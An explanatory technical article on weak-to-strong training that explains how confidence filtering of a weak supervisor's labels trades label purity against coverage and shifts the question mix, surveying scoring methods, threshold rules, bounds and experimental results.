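# Confidence filtering of weak labels and the distribution shift it causes in weak-to-strong training

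## Weak-to-strong training and why its labels are filtered

In weak-to-strong training, a capable AI model (the strong student) learns a task from answers written by a less capable model (the weak supervisor), many of which are wrong. Confidence filtering is a simple response that scores each answer by how likely it is to be right, without looking at the true answer, and keeps only the high-scoring answers for training. This removes errors, but it also leaves fewer questions to learn from, and those tend to be the easier and more common ones. The student therefore trains on a different mix of questions from the one it will later face. Researchers disagree about how much harm this difference does.

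Research on weak-to-strong training began as a way to study human supervision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of steering language models, people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. AI safety research may also include work that is hard to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People could still rate such work, but their ratings would be weak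 labels, meaning training targets that may be wrong.

### The experiment

Nobody had a superhuman model to test in 2023, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman one. Their experiment has three steps.

1. They make the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small model (training an already trained model further) on correct answers. For the language tasks they split each dataset in half and keep related questions in the same half. The small model trains on the first half and then labels the second, so its mistakes are the ones it makes on unfamiliar questions.
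2. They fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model could do with perfect supervision.

The researchers then give all three models the same test and grade their answers against the correct ones. A weak label was a probability on the language tasks, such as 0.8 for "yes", and a single move on the chess puzzles.

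The large model might do more than imitate its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal before the experiment starts. A model that can write complicated code plausibly has some latent ability to judge whether code follows an instruction. The supervisor then only has to draw out that ability, which may be easier than teaching it from scratch.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why weak-to-strong training may work better in experiments, where a small model stands in for the human supervisor, than it would with humans supervising superhuman models. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more readily than a large model copies a small model's errors. Second, the large models had already read plenty of human-level work in their original training, but a future model's training data would not contain examples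 of superhuman skills.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise the three scores in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 72%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 available points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. A student that reproduces its supervisor's answers exactly has a PGR of 0%, one that matches the ceiling has 100%, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

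The PGR formula divides by the gap between the weak score and the ceiling, so a narrow gap magnifies small differences in accuracy. In the invented example, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 5 points. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct to GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The weak score was 74.8% and the ceiling 80.36%, so each point of accuracy changed PGR by about 18 points. The test had 1,319 questions. At that size, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of questions alone, or roughly 20 points of PGR. The gap can also close altogether. EleutherAI, a group that studies open models, ran the experiment on 25 datasets and left four of them out of its comparisons because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored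 almost perfectly.

PGR can also exceed 100%, since the ceiling is the score of one model after one training run. A student trained on better-chosen examples, or on answers that are easier to learn from, can beat it. Shi and colleagues' best student on GSM8K scored 81.50%, a PGR of 120.5%. A PGR above 100% can also come from luck. On a 500-question sample of MATH, a set of competition problems, one of their DeepSeek students scored 21.2% against a ceiling of 19.6%, a lead of eight questions and a PGR of 119.51%. When they tested the same models on 5,000 questions, PGR fell to 98.52%.

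Percentages from different papers may also not be comparable, because they can use different baselines. PGR starts from the supervisor's score and ignores how good the student was before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a similar-looking percentage called recovery, which starts from the untrained student's score. In one of its experiments, the supervisor averaged 43.1% on multiple-choice science and common-sense questions. The student scored 65.1% untrained, 69.3% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 73.8% after training on correct labels. Training on the weak labels therefore gave a recovery of 48% but a PGR of 85%, and the student would have had a PGR of 72% without any training.

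### Results from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 yes-or-no language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and rose above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were weakest in reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students there usually recovered about 10% of the gap, which is a concern because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers use human judgement.

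Burns and colleagues improved on this by adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they disagree with the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI later used a small Qwen model to supervise Llama 3 8B and found the basic effect on all 21 of its informative datasets, but none of the improvements it tried helped consistently.

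By 2026 researchers were using AI agents to work on part of the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first set a human benchmark. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on confident weak labels, and reached a best PGR of 0.23 on a chat-preference task. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and used the test scores to guide their search, so results on other tasks are better evidence of how well their methods work. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, two tasks the agents had not worked on while developing it. However, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant improvement at commercial scale, on Claude Sonnet 4.

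In other recent work, Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small separate network to predict which weak labels are right. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, doubt that weak supervisors can supply reliable labels for complex outputs, and have the weak model criticise the strong model's attempts instead.

### Why a student copies mistakes

Training teaches the student to match wrong labels as much as right ones. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, the student would learn to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including its errors, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. Weak-to-strong training therefore works only to the extent that the student doesn't fit its training labels perfectly.

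Burns and colleagues found that students copied their supervisors' errors. Students often agreed with their supervisors on a larger share of test questions than the supervisors got right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the two must share a wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions. Another sign of copying was that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, but this isn't a usable method because it requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

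The effect of errors in the weak labels depends largely on whether the student can predict them. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares training on such labels to reading a textbook full of typos. A reader who expects grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because the student can learn the pattern. The post also argues that a strong enough student should eventually learn to predict its supervisor's other errors too, so students may become more likely to learn these errors as the gap between the models grows.

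In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) consider a simple student that fits its labels as closely as a fixed set of features allows, with error measured as a squared distance. The supervisor's error then splits into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it cannot represent, which it drops. If the student can also represent the true answer, its improvement over the supervisor equals the size of the dropped part. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, compares such results to the Pythagorean theorem, because the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole. A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine what its student will learn. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

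### The filter and its two costs

Filtering is meant to remove wrong labels before the student trains on them. Each weak label gets a confidence score, which estimates how likely the label is to be correct, and the experimenter drops every example that scores below a chosen threshold. If the scores are reasonably accurate, a larger share of the remaining labels is correct and the student has fewer mistakes to copy. One drawback is that the student has fewer examples, and some of the dropped ones had correct labels or errors it would not have copied anyway. Another is that the remaining examples differ in kind from the dropped ones. Shi and colleagues note that the questions on which a weak model has low confidence are often harder or on less common topics. Burns and colleagues tried a filter in 2023 and found it useful only when the weak labels were very bad. Shi and colleagues later tried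 to reduce both drawbacks by having the trained student answer the dropped questions.

Examples that pass the confidence threshold form the retained set, and the rest form the discarded set. Coverage is the retained share of the original examples. Purity, a term used by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, is the share of retained labels that are correct, and label noise is one minus purity. In an invented example, a supervisor labels 10,000 questions, half easy and half hard, and gets 70% right. A filter keeps 4,500 of the easy questions and 1,500 of the hard ones, and 5,100 of those 6,000 labels are correct. Coverage is therefore 60% and purity is 85%. The filter reduces the number of wrong labels from 3,000 to 900, but it also discards 1,900 correct labels.

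The mix has changed too. Hard questions were 50% of the pool and are 25% of the retained set. In general, the new share of any kind of question is its old share, times the fraction of that kind that the filter keeps, divided by coverage:

new share = old share × fraction kept / coverage

If half the questions are hard, and the filter keeps 30% of the hard questions and 60% of all questions, then hard questions make up 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25 of the student's training set. If they still make up half of the test, the student faces a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of questions it trained on and the mix it sees in testing or use. A filter that keeps the same fraction of every kind of question doesn't shift the mix, even if that fraction is small.

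Label purity and distribution shift can vary independently. Even if every label in the retained set were correct, three quarters of the questions would still be easy. Burns and colleagues draw a related distinction between training on easy questions with correct labels, where the problem lies in which questions the student sees, and their main experiment, where it lies mostly in the labels. Filtering reduces label errors but can skew the selection of questions. An experimenter with the correct answers can measure both effects. Someone supervising a model on work that no one can check would know the coverage exactly but could only estimate the purity.

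## How the confidence of a weak label is scored and a threshold chosen

A confidence score can't use the correct answer, so it is based on indirect signs that the label is right, such as the probability the supervisor gave its answer or whether the supervisor gives the same answer when asked again.

### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest score is the supervisor's own probability for its answer. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each one, so this score costs nothing beyond producing the label. Multiplying the token probabilities together would penalise long answers, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues average their logarithms in one of their comparison methods:

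score = (1 / T) × Σ log p(token t | question, earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. When the task is to pick from a few classes, the score can be the probability of the chosen class.

The average becomes less informative when an answer includes a long chain of reasoning, because most of the tokens are routine wording. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how uncertain small models were about each token, using entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token. Entropy averaged 0.223 over whole solutions but only 0.054 at the token that gave the answer. Scoring only that token doesn't solve the problem, because the models were as certain of answers that disagreed with the majority as of answers that agreed with it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter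 Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off. A higher answer probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when it was on.

Another option that takes little compute is to ask the supervisor how confident it is. When this fails, it is usually because the stated confidence is high whether the answer is right or wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence that models stated in correct and incorrect answers. Models also stated more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as a user's. For one group of wrong answers, stated confidence was close to zero when the answers appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's.

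### Scores from repeated answers

Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the same final answer. Shi and colleagues had the supervisor write ten step-by-step solutions to each mathematics problem, with enough randomness for the solutions to differ. The most common final answer became the weak label:

confidence = samples giving that answer / all samples

If a weak supervisor samples ten solutions to a question and seven end in 42, the label is 42 and its confidence is 70%. In one study, label accuracy rose with the confidence threshold. The method requires ten full solutions per question, and the score is still coarse. If a supervisor would give some answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer's share among ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so some labels fall on the wrong side of a threshold by chance. The method also needs final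 answers that software can compare, which essays and large programs don't have.

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, vary the question as well. They reorder the options of multiple-choice questions and have GPT-4o reword open-ended ones, then measure how widely the supervisor's answers spread:

H = − Σ p(answer) × log p(answer)

H is the entropy of the answers, and p(answer) is the share of responses that gave that answer. In the paper's example, five versions of a question produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The shares are 0.2 for "2%" and 0.4 each for "5%" and "10%". With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.4 × 0.916, or about 1.05. Five identical answers would give 0 and five different ones 1.61, so low entropy means high confidence. Entropy depends on the shares of all the answers, while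 self-consistency is the share of only the most common one. A 40–40–20 split and a 40–20–20–20 split both have a self-consistency of 40%, but their entropies are 1.05 and 1.33.

On all four of Guo and Yang's datasets, label accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose. Reordering the options also helps because a supervisor that tends to choose option B will look consistent when given the same question ten times, but not when the order of the options changes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that part of models' agreement with themselves on multiple-choice science questions came from such position preferences.

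The method requires several queries per question, and rewording needs a second model, but it needs only answers from the supervisor, so it could also work with human labellers. Guo and Yang keep or drop each question together with all its answers. If the question in their example passed the threshold, the student would train on "2%", "5%" and "10%" as answers to versions of the same question.

### Scores from comparing labels

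A filter can also keep a label only when two supervisors agree on it, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues did in another of their comparison methods. This requires twice as much labelling, and because the supervisors either agree or don't, there is no threshold to adjust. The method helps only if the supervisors make different mistakes. If two supervisors each get 70% of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 3% of the time, so 94% of the retained labels are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question, and only 70% of the retained labels are correct. Real models share some errors. Ding compared OpenAI's models with three sizes of Claude and found that the two smaller sizes chose the same wrong answers as OpenAI's models more often than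 chance would predict.

The cut statistic compares labels across questions. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag used it in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022) on labels from simple rules, such as marking a review as positive if it contains the word "good".

1. A pretrained model turns each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples are close together.
2. The method links each example to its 20 nearest neighbours. A link between examples i and j has weight w = 1 / (1 + distance), so closer neighbours count for more.
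3. For each example, it adds up the weights of the links to neighbours with a different label. This total is J.
4. It compares J with the total to expect if labels had no relation to position, using z = (J − μ) / σ.

If P is the share of all examples that carry example i's label, then μ = (1 − P) Σw and σ² = P(1 − P) Σw². Suppose half of all reviews have a positive label, and a positive review has 20 equally distant neighbours, of which 4 are negative. If labels were assigned at random, an average of 10 neighbours would be negative, with a standard deviation of 2.24, so z = (4 − 10) / 2.24 = −2.7. The filter keeps the examples with the lowest z.

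On a set of Yelp reviews, the cut statistic selected more accurate labels than entropy did for all five ways of combining the rules, and Lang and colleagues also report gains in the classifiers trained on the selected labels. The score needs no further queries to the supervisor, but it depends on a representation in which neighbours usually share an answer. It therefore suits sentiment labels better than arithmetic problems, since two nearly identical problems can have different answers. It also misses a mistake that the supervisor makes across a cluster of similar examples, because the wrong labels match those of their neighbours.

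### Neural trust functions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, which they call a neural trust function, to predict whether a weak label is correct. Its input is the supervisor's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token, taken from the last layer at the last token of the answer. By that point the model has processed the question and any reasoning. They run the supervisor on questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and train the network to tell the two apart. The network then gives each new weak label a score between 0 and 1. Scoring takes little extra compute because the supervisor already computes the hidden state while writing the label, but it requires access to the model's internals. In a chess test, the AUC, which measures how well the scores separate correct labels from incorrect ones, was 0.96 with the last token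 of the answer and 0.74 with the last token of the question.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that ranks perfectly has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report these figures:

| Task and weak supervisor | AUC | Purity of retained labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science and common sense (Qwen3 0.6B) | 0.92 | 98% |
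| Olympiad-level mathematics, Omni-MATH (Qwen3 1.7B) | 0.83 | 69% |
| Competition mathematics, MATH (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles (Qwen3 0.6B) | 0.91 | 95% |

The two mathematics rows have nearly the same AUC but very different purity. One possible reason is that purity also depends on how many labels were correct before filtering. A filter that passes 80% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones reaches a purity of 97% if the supervisor was right on 80% of the questions, but only 67% if it was right on 20%.

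The multiple-choice figure is an average over five datasets. AUC was 0.997 or higher on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained this function on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. According to MMLU's documentation, its training set of about 100,000 questions includes some from ARC and OpenBookQA, so some of the questions behind the near-perfect AUCs may have been in the function's training data. The SciQ and SocialIQA results are probably better guides to how it would perform on new material.

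Unlike the other scores, a trust function requires correct answers to some questions. In the chess test, AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The labelled questions can come from a different dataset, often an easier one, as long as the task has the same format. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a function on chess puzzles and applied it to multiple-choice questions, AUC dropped to 0.56, little better than chance. This limits the method's use for supervising new kinds of work, since someone would first need verified answers in the same format.

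### Calibration and confident errors

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the labels are correct, so that labels scored around 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group the labels by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Calibration makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee that the score separates right labels from wrong ones. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, scoring every label 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for filtering. The chess-trained trust function came close to this on multiple-choice questions, where its ECE was only 0.03 but it could barely tell correct labels from wrong ones.

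Self-consistency can be badly calibrated on hard questions. In Ding's study, 53 people on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time, yet its average self-consistency was 89%. A filter that required at least 80% of samples to agree would have kept 77% of the majority answers and raised the share that were right only from 48% to 52%. The course runs didn't record exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and found the same accuracy and average self-consistency.

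Raising the threshold can't remove an error if the supervisor gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, because that label already has the highest possible score. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose results Althoubi summarises, looked for questions on which a model repeated one wrong answer across fifteen samples. A detector that measured how much the samples differed in meaning had an AUC of 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.88 on errors that varied between samples. The repeated errors did not become rarer in larger models.

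Supervisors that reason before answering may be more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, which self-consistency then scores as confident. In all ten combinations of dataset and model size that Althoubi compared, turning reasoning on raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the smaller model on 500 competition problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also improved accuracy, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell by a factor of about 2.7. A reasoning supervisor would therefore write fewer wrong labels, but self-consistency would probably catch a smaller share of them.

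Self-consistency seems to work best on questions the supervisor can mostly answer, where filtering is least needed. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that self-consistency tracks accuracy well on short-answer tasks such as MATH and TriviaQA. But on the hard science questions in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, one small model was less accurate where its samples agreed most than where they agreed least. The errors that remain after filtering may also be the ones students copy most easily, because a mistake the supervisor makes every time is more likely to follow a pattern than an intermittent one.

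### Inputs the supervisor has not seen before

Weak labels get worse when the inputs differ from those the supervisor trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, to label photographs with one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur. They trained a stronger vision model, the student, on those labels and tested it on images with the same corruption, so only the supervisor faced images unlike those it had trained on. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions, averaged over two versions of the experiment.

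In the version that used AlexNet without further training, the supervisor scored 56% on clean images and the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 74%. On images with altered brightness, the supervisor scored 43% and PGR fell to 40%. On images distorted as if seen through frosted glass, the supervisor scored 11% and PGR was −9%.

Jeon and colleagues also tested a form of agreement filtering, using wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images that differed from the supervisors' training data in location, hospital or date. Training only on images that all the supervisors labelled the same way gave an average PGR of 11.1%, compared with 10.4% for training on everything. Their own method reached 16.1%. It starts with the images on which the supervisors agree, then uses all the images and learns how much weight to give each supervisor. The supervisors differed only in their random seeds,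 but their accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. A supervisor's accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it elsewhere, and the same may be true of a confidence score calibrated on familiar data.

### Choosing the threshold

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed share of the examples. Guo and Yang keep the half with the lowest entropy, which does not require knowing the correct answers. But the purity of the kept labels (the fraction that are correct) is unknown, and it can be low if the supervisor is poor. Scores with few possible values also produce ties. With five sampled answers per question, for instance, entropy can take only seven values, so keeping exactly half may require choosing among tied questions.

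Uzunoğlu and colleagues also kept a fixed number of top-scoring labels in their main experiments. On the multiple-choice tasks, this number was the count of correct weak labels, up to 2,000. This made the comparison between scores fair, but someone without the correct answers would have to estimate that count.

A single cut-off can also favour one class of answer. If a supervisor is more confident about positive reviews than negative ones, the retained set will be mostly positive. Lang and colleagues describe a version of their filter that ranks each class separately and keeps examples in proportion to the true class frequencies, although they didn't use it in their experiments. If half of 1,000 reviews are truly positive and the target is to keep 40% of them all, this version would keep the 200 highest-ranked reviews in each class. It requires knowing the class frequencies, and it doesn't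 balance the difficulty or topic of the questions.

Other researchers choose the threshold by trying several. Lang and colleagues tested keeping ten different shares of the weakly labelled data, from 10% to 100%, and chose the one whose classifier scored best on a labelled validation set. Shi and colleagues trained a student at each of several self-consistency thresholds. The best threshold was 70% in three of their four combinations of model and dataset, but 30% for DeepSeek on MATH, where the student scored 21.2%, compared with 16.4% at 70%. A threshold that works in one setting may therefore work poorly in another. Shi and colleagues also compared the students on the test questions, so their best results are somewhat optimistic. They leave automatic threshold selection to future work.

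Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a rule that aims for a chosen level of label noise without training a student for each candidate. It needs a calibration set, a sample of the new questions with correct answers. For each candidate threshold θ, the experimenter counts the calibration labels that score at least θ, called n(θ), and finds the share of them that are wrong, called r(θ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, then gives an upper limit on the true noise:

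U(θ) = r(θ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2 n(θ)) )

For a threshold fixed in advance, the true noise is at most U(θ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule is to use the lowest threshold for which U(θ) is at or below the target.

In the chess experiment, the target noise was 10%, δ was also 10%, and the calibration set had 3,000 puzzles. The selected threshold was 0.895, which retained 16.1% of a separate pool of puzzles. About 474 calibration puzzles passed, so the square-root term was √(2.303 / 948), or 4.9 percentage points. For the total to stay within 10%, at most 24 of those 474 labels (5.1%) could be wrong. With fewer than 116 puzzles above the threshold, the square-root term alone would exceed 10%, and the threshold would fail even if every label were correct. Much of the low coverage therefore results from the small calibration set.

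The noise in the separate pool stayed below 10%, but the formal guarantee applies only to one threshold chosen in advance, whereas the rule searches through 3,000 candidates and could pick one that passed by luck. After the standard correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates, the lowest limit for any threshold was 15.1%, so none met the target. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest trying only about 100 thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one part of the calibration set and checking it on another. Even with 100 candidates, the square-root term for 474 puzzles would be 8.5 points, so at most 6 of the labels could be wrong if the threshold is to meet the 10% target.

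The rule also assumes that the calibration questions are a fair sample of the pool. It limits only the average noise, so the noise can be much higher among the hard questions that pass. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered Qwen3 1.7B's answers to Omni-MATH down to a fixed number, about 80% of the retained answers to the easiest group of problems were correct. In the hardest group, only 14 answers passed the filter, and 3 of them were correct.

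## Fewer wrong labels against fewer examples

The trade-off between label accuracy and the number of examples is easiest to analyse if the filter leaves the mix of questions unchanged, although real filters rarely do. Under that assumption, a bound on the student's error gives a simple rule for when filtering should help, but experiments only partly support the rule.

### A bound on the student's error

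Lang and colleagues proved their bound for tasks with two possible answers, 0 and 1. It uses two noise rates:

- α is the share of examples labelled 1 whose true answer is 0.
- γ is the share of examples labelled 0 whose true answer is 1.

If a supervisor labels 1,000 reviews positive and 300 of them are negative, α is 30%. The error rate among its negative labels can be different, since its positive labels may be more reliable than its negative ones.

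The theorem concerns balanced error, which is the average of the student's error rate on true 0s and its error rate on true 1s. Excess error is the student's balanced error minus that of the best classifier the student could have learned. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

excess error ≤ 1 / (1 − α − γ) × √( (V + log(1/δ)) / (m × s) )

Here m is the number of retained examples, s is the share of them with the rarer label, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the student is. Quadrupling m halves the bound. The theorem requires α + γ to be less than 1, because when the sum is 1 the labels carry no information about the true answers.

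The noise term comes from an exact relation between two errors:

true error = (error against the weak labels − (α + γ)/2) / (1 − α − γ)

If both noise rates are 30%, a perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of the weak labels, and a classifier with a true error of 10% disagrees with 34%. A 10-point difference in true error therefore produces only a 4-point difference in disagreement, so the student needs many examples to tell the two classifiers apart. If both noise rates are 5%, the difference in disagreement is 9 points.

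The term s accounts for class balance. The product m × s is the number of retained examples with the rarer label, so a filter that keeps 1,000 positive reviews and 100 negative ones gets the same bound as one that keeps 100 of each.

The proof also needs a strong assumption called conditional independence. Lang and colleagues considered chest X-rays that simple rules label from the radiologist's notes, while the student sees only the image. Among patients with the same true diagnosis, the notes must carry no information about the image. The rules' mistakes among these patients are then unrelated to what the student sees. The filter also works from the notes, so within each diagnosis it keeps a representative sample of the X-rays. The assumption fails in ordinary weak-to-strong training, where both models read the same question, and a question that confuses the supervisor is often hard for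 the student too.

### When a filter breaks even

Suppose a filter keeps a share β of the examples, changes the noise rates to α′ and γ′, and preserves the balance between the two labels. The flexibility of the student and the original number of examples then cancel out, and filtering lowers the bound if

β(1 − α′ − γ′)² > (1 − α − γ)²

With both noise rates at 30%, the right-hand side is 0.4², or 0.16. Three invented filters compare as follows:

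| Share kept | Each noise rate | β(1 − α′ − γ′)² | Change in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 30% | 0.160 | none |
| 50% | 15% | 0.245 | 19% lower |
| 20% | 5% | 0.162 | under 1% lower |
| 10% | 2% | 0.092 | 32% higher |

When the two noise rates are equal, the squared term can be read as how much a noisy label is worth relative to a correct one. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, cite this as a classical result for random errors. By this measure, 10,000 labels with 30% noise are worth 1,600 correct ones. If filtering keeps half of them at 15% noise, the remaining labels are worth 2,450 correct ones, but if it keeps a tenth at 2% noise, they are worth only about 920.

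The rule also sets a minimum coverage. Even a filter that removed every error would have to keep more than (1 − α − γ)² of the examples. With equal noise rates, that minimum is 4% for labels that are 60% accurate, 16% at 70% accuracy, 36% at 80% and 64% at 90%, so a filter can drop fewer examples when the original labels are more accurate.

A filter is less likely to lower the bound if it removes one label more often than the other. If the rarer label falls from 50% of the examples to 20%, the value for keeping half the examples at 15% noise drops from 0.245 to 0.098, and filtering raises the bound. For filtering to lower the bound in this example, the rarer label must make up at least a third of the retained set.

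In practice, the loss of examples can nearly cancel the benefit of more accurate labels. Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, to label images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or healthy. The labels were 72.8% accurate, and a confidence filter that kept about 51% of the images raised this to 83.6%. If the mistakes were evenly split between the two labels, the value rose from 0.208 to 0.230, which lowers the bound by only 5%.

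These figures all compare upper bounds on error, not measured errors. A student's actual error can be far below its bound, so the student with the smaller bound may not have the smaller error. The rule is also suspect because it doesn't depend on the size of the original set. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives exact error curves for a simplified learner and finds that the point at which a small selected set beats the full one depends on the amount of data as well as its quality.

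### What filtering did in experiments

Lang and colleagues ran the broadest test, on WRENCH, a benchmark whose labels come from simple rules. They tested every combination of seven text datasets, five ways of merging the rules' answers, and two students, the small language models BERT and RoBERTa. Filtering with the cut statistic improved average test accuracy in 61 of the 70 settings, and the mean gain over all 70 was 3.65 points. In one setting on SemEval, a set of 1,749 sentences, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 91.1%. But on AG News, which has 96,000 training examples, no setting gained more than 1.7 points and a few lost slightly.

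These results favour filtering partly because Lang and colleagues used correctly labelled validation data to choose what share of the examples to keep, and keeping everything was one of the options. Filtering could therefore lose only when the validation and test results disagreed. Someone without validation data would have to set the share in advance, and the best fixed share was 60%, with a median gain of 1.7 points. A small validation set was often enough to choose the share. With 100 validation examples instead of the full set, BERT's gain on SemEval (with majority voting) fell only from 7.3 points to 6.8, but its gain on the IMDb film reviews fell from 3.5 to 0.6.

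Very strict filters did worse than no filter on the two datasets for which Lang and colleagues plotted the whole curve. They attribute this to the small number of examples and the imbalance of labels, the two quantities under the square root in their theorem.

Burns and colleagues found confidence filtering much less useful. They kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, at about 60% accuracy, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. They saw the same pattern on language tasks and chess puzzles, even though the supervisors' confidence was mostly well calibrated. They did not fully tune the method in these preliminary experiments.

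The break-even rule predicts roughly this pattern for two-answer tasks. At 60% accuracy, a filter that keeps 20% of the examples lowers the bound if more than 72% of the retained labels are correct. At 70% accuracy, about 95% must be correct, and at 80% the filter cannot lower the bound even if every retained label is correct. Burns and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against very strict filters on fairly good labels, but it is little evidence either way about a filter that keeps half of the examples.

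Guo and Yang did keep half, choosing the questions on which the supervisor's answers varied least. They tested four datasets with four pairs of models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Averaged over the four pairs, the students' accuracy was:

| Dataset | No filter | Filtered, same number of examples | Filtered, all variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence's ending) | 82.7% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
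| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.7% | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 67.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 7.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |

Each filtered version beat the unfiltered student in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model pair. The version with all variations lost 5.1 points on MMLU with Mistral 7B as the student, and the same-size version lost 1.2 points on HellaSwag with Llama 2 13B. The GSM8K differences are too small to mean much, since none exceeds 1.3 points and the standard error of a difference on that test is about 1 point.

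The large gain on ETHICS mostly makes up for poor results without filtering. Students trained on all the labels scored between 61% and 73%, each worse than its supervisor, which scored 79% or 89%. The paper doesn't explain why these students did worse.

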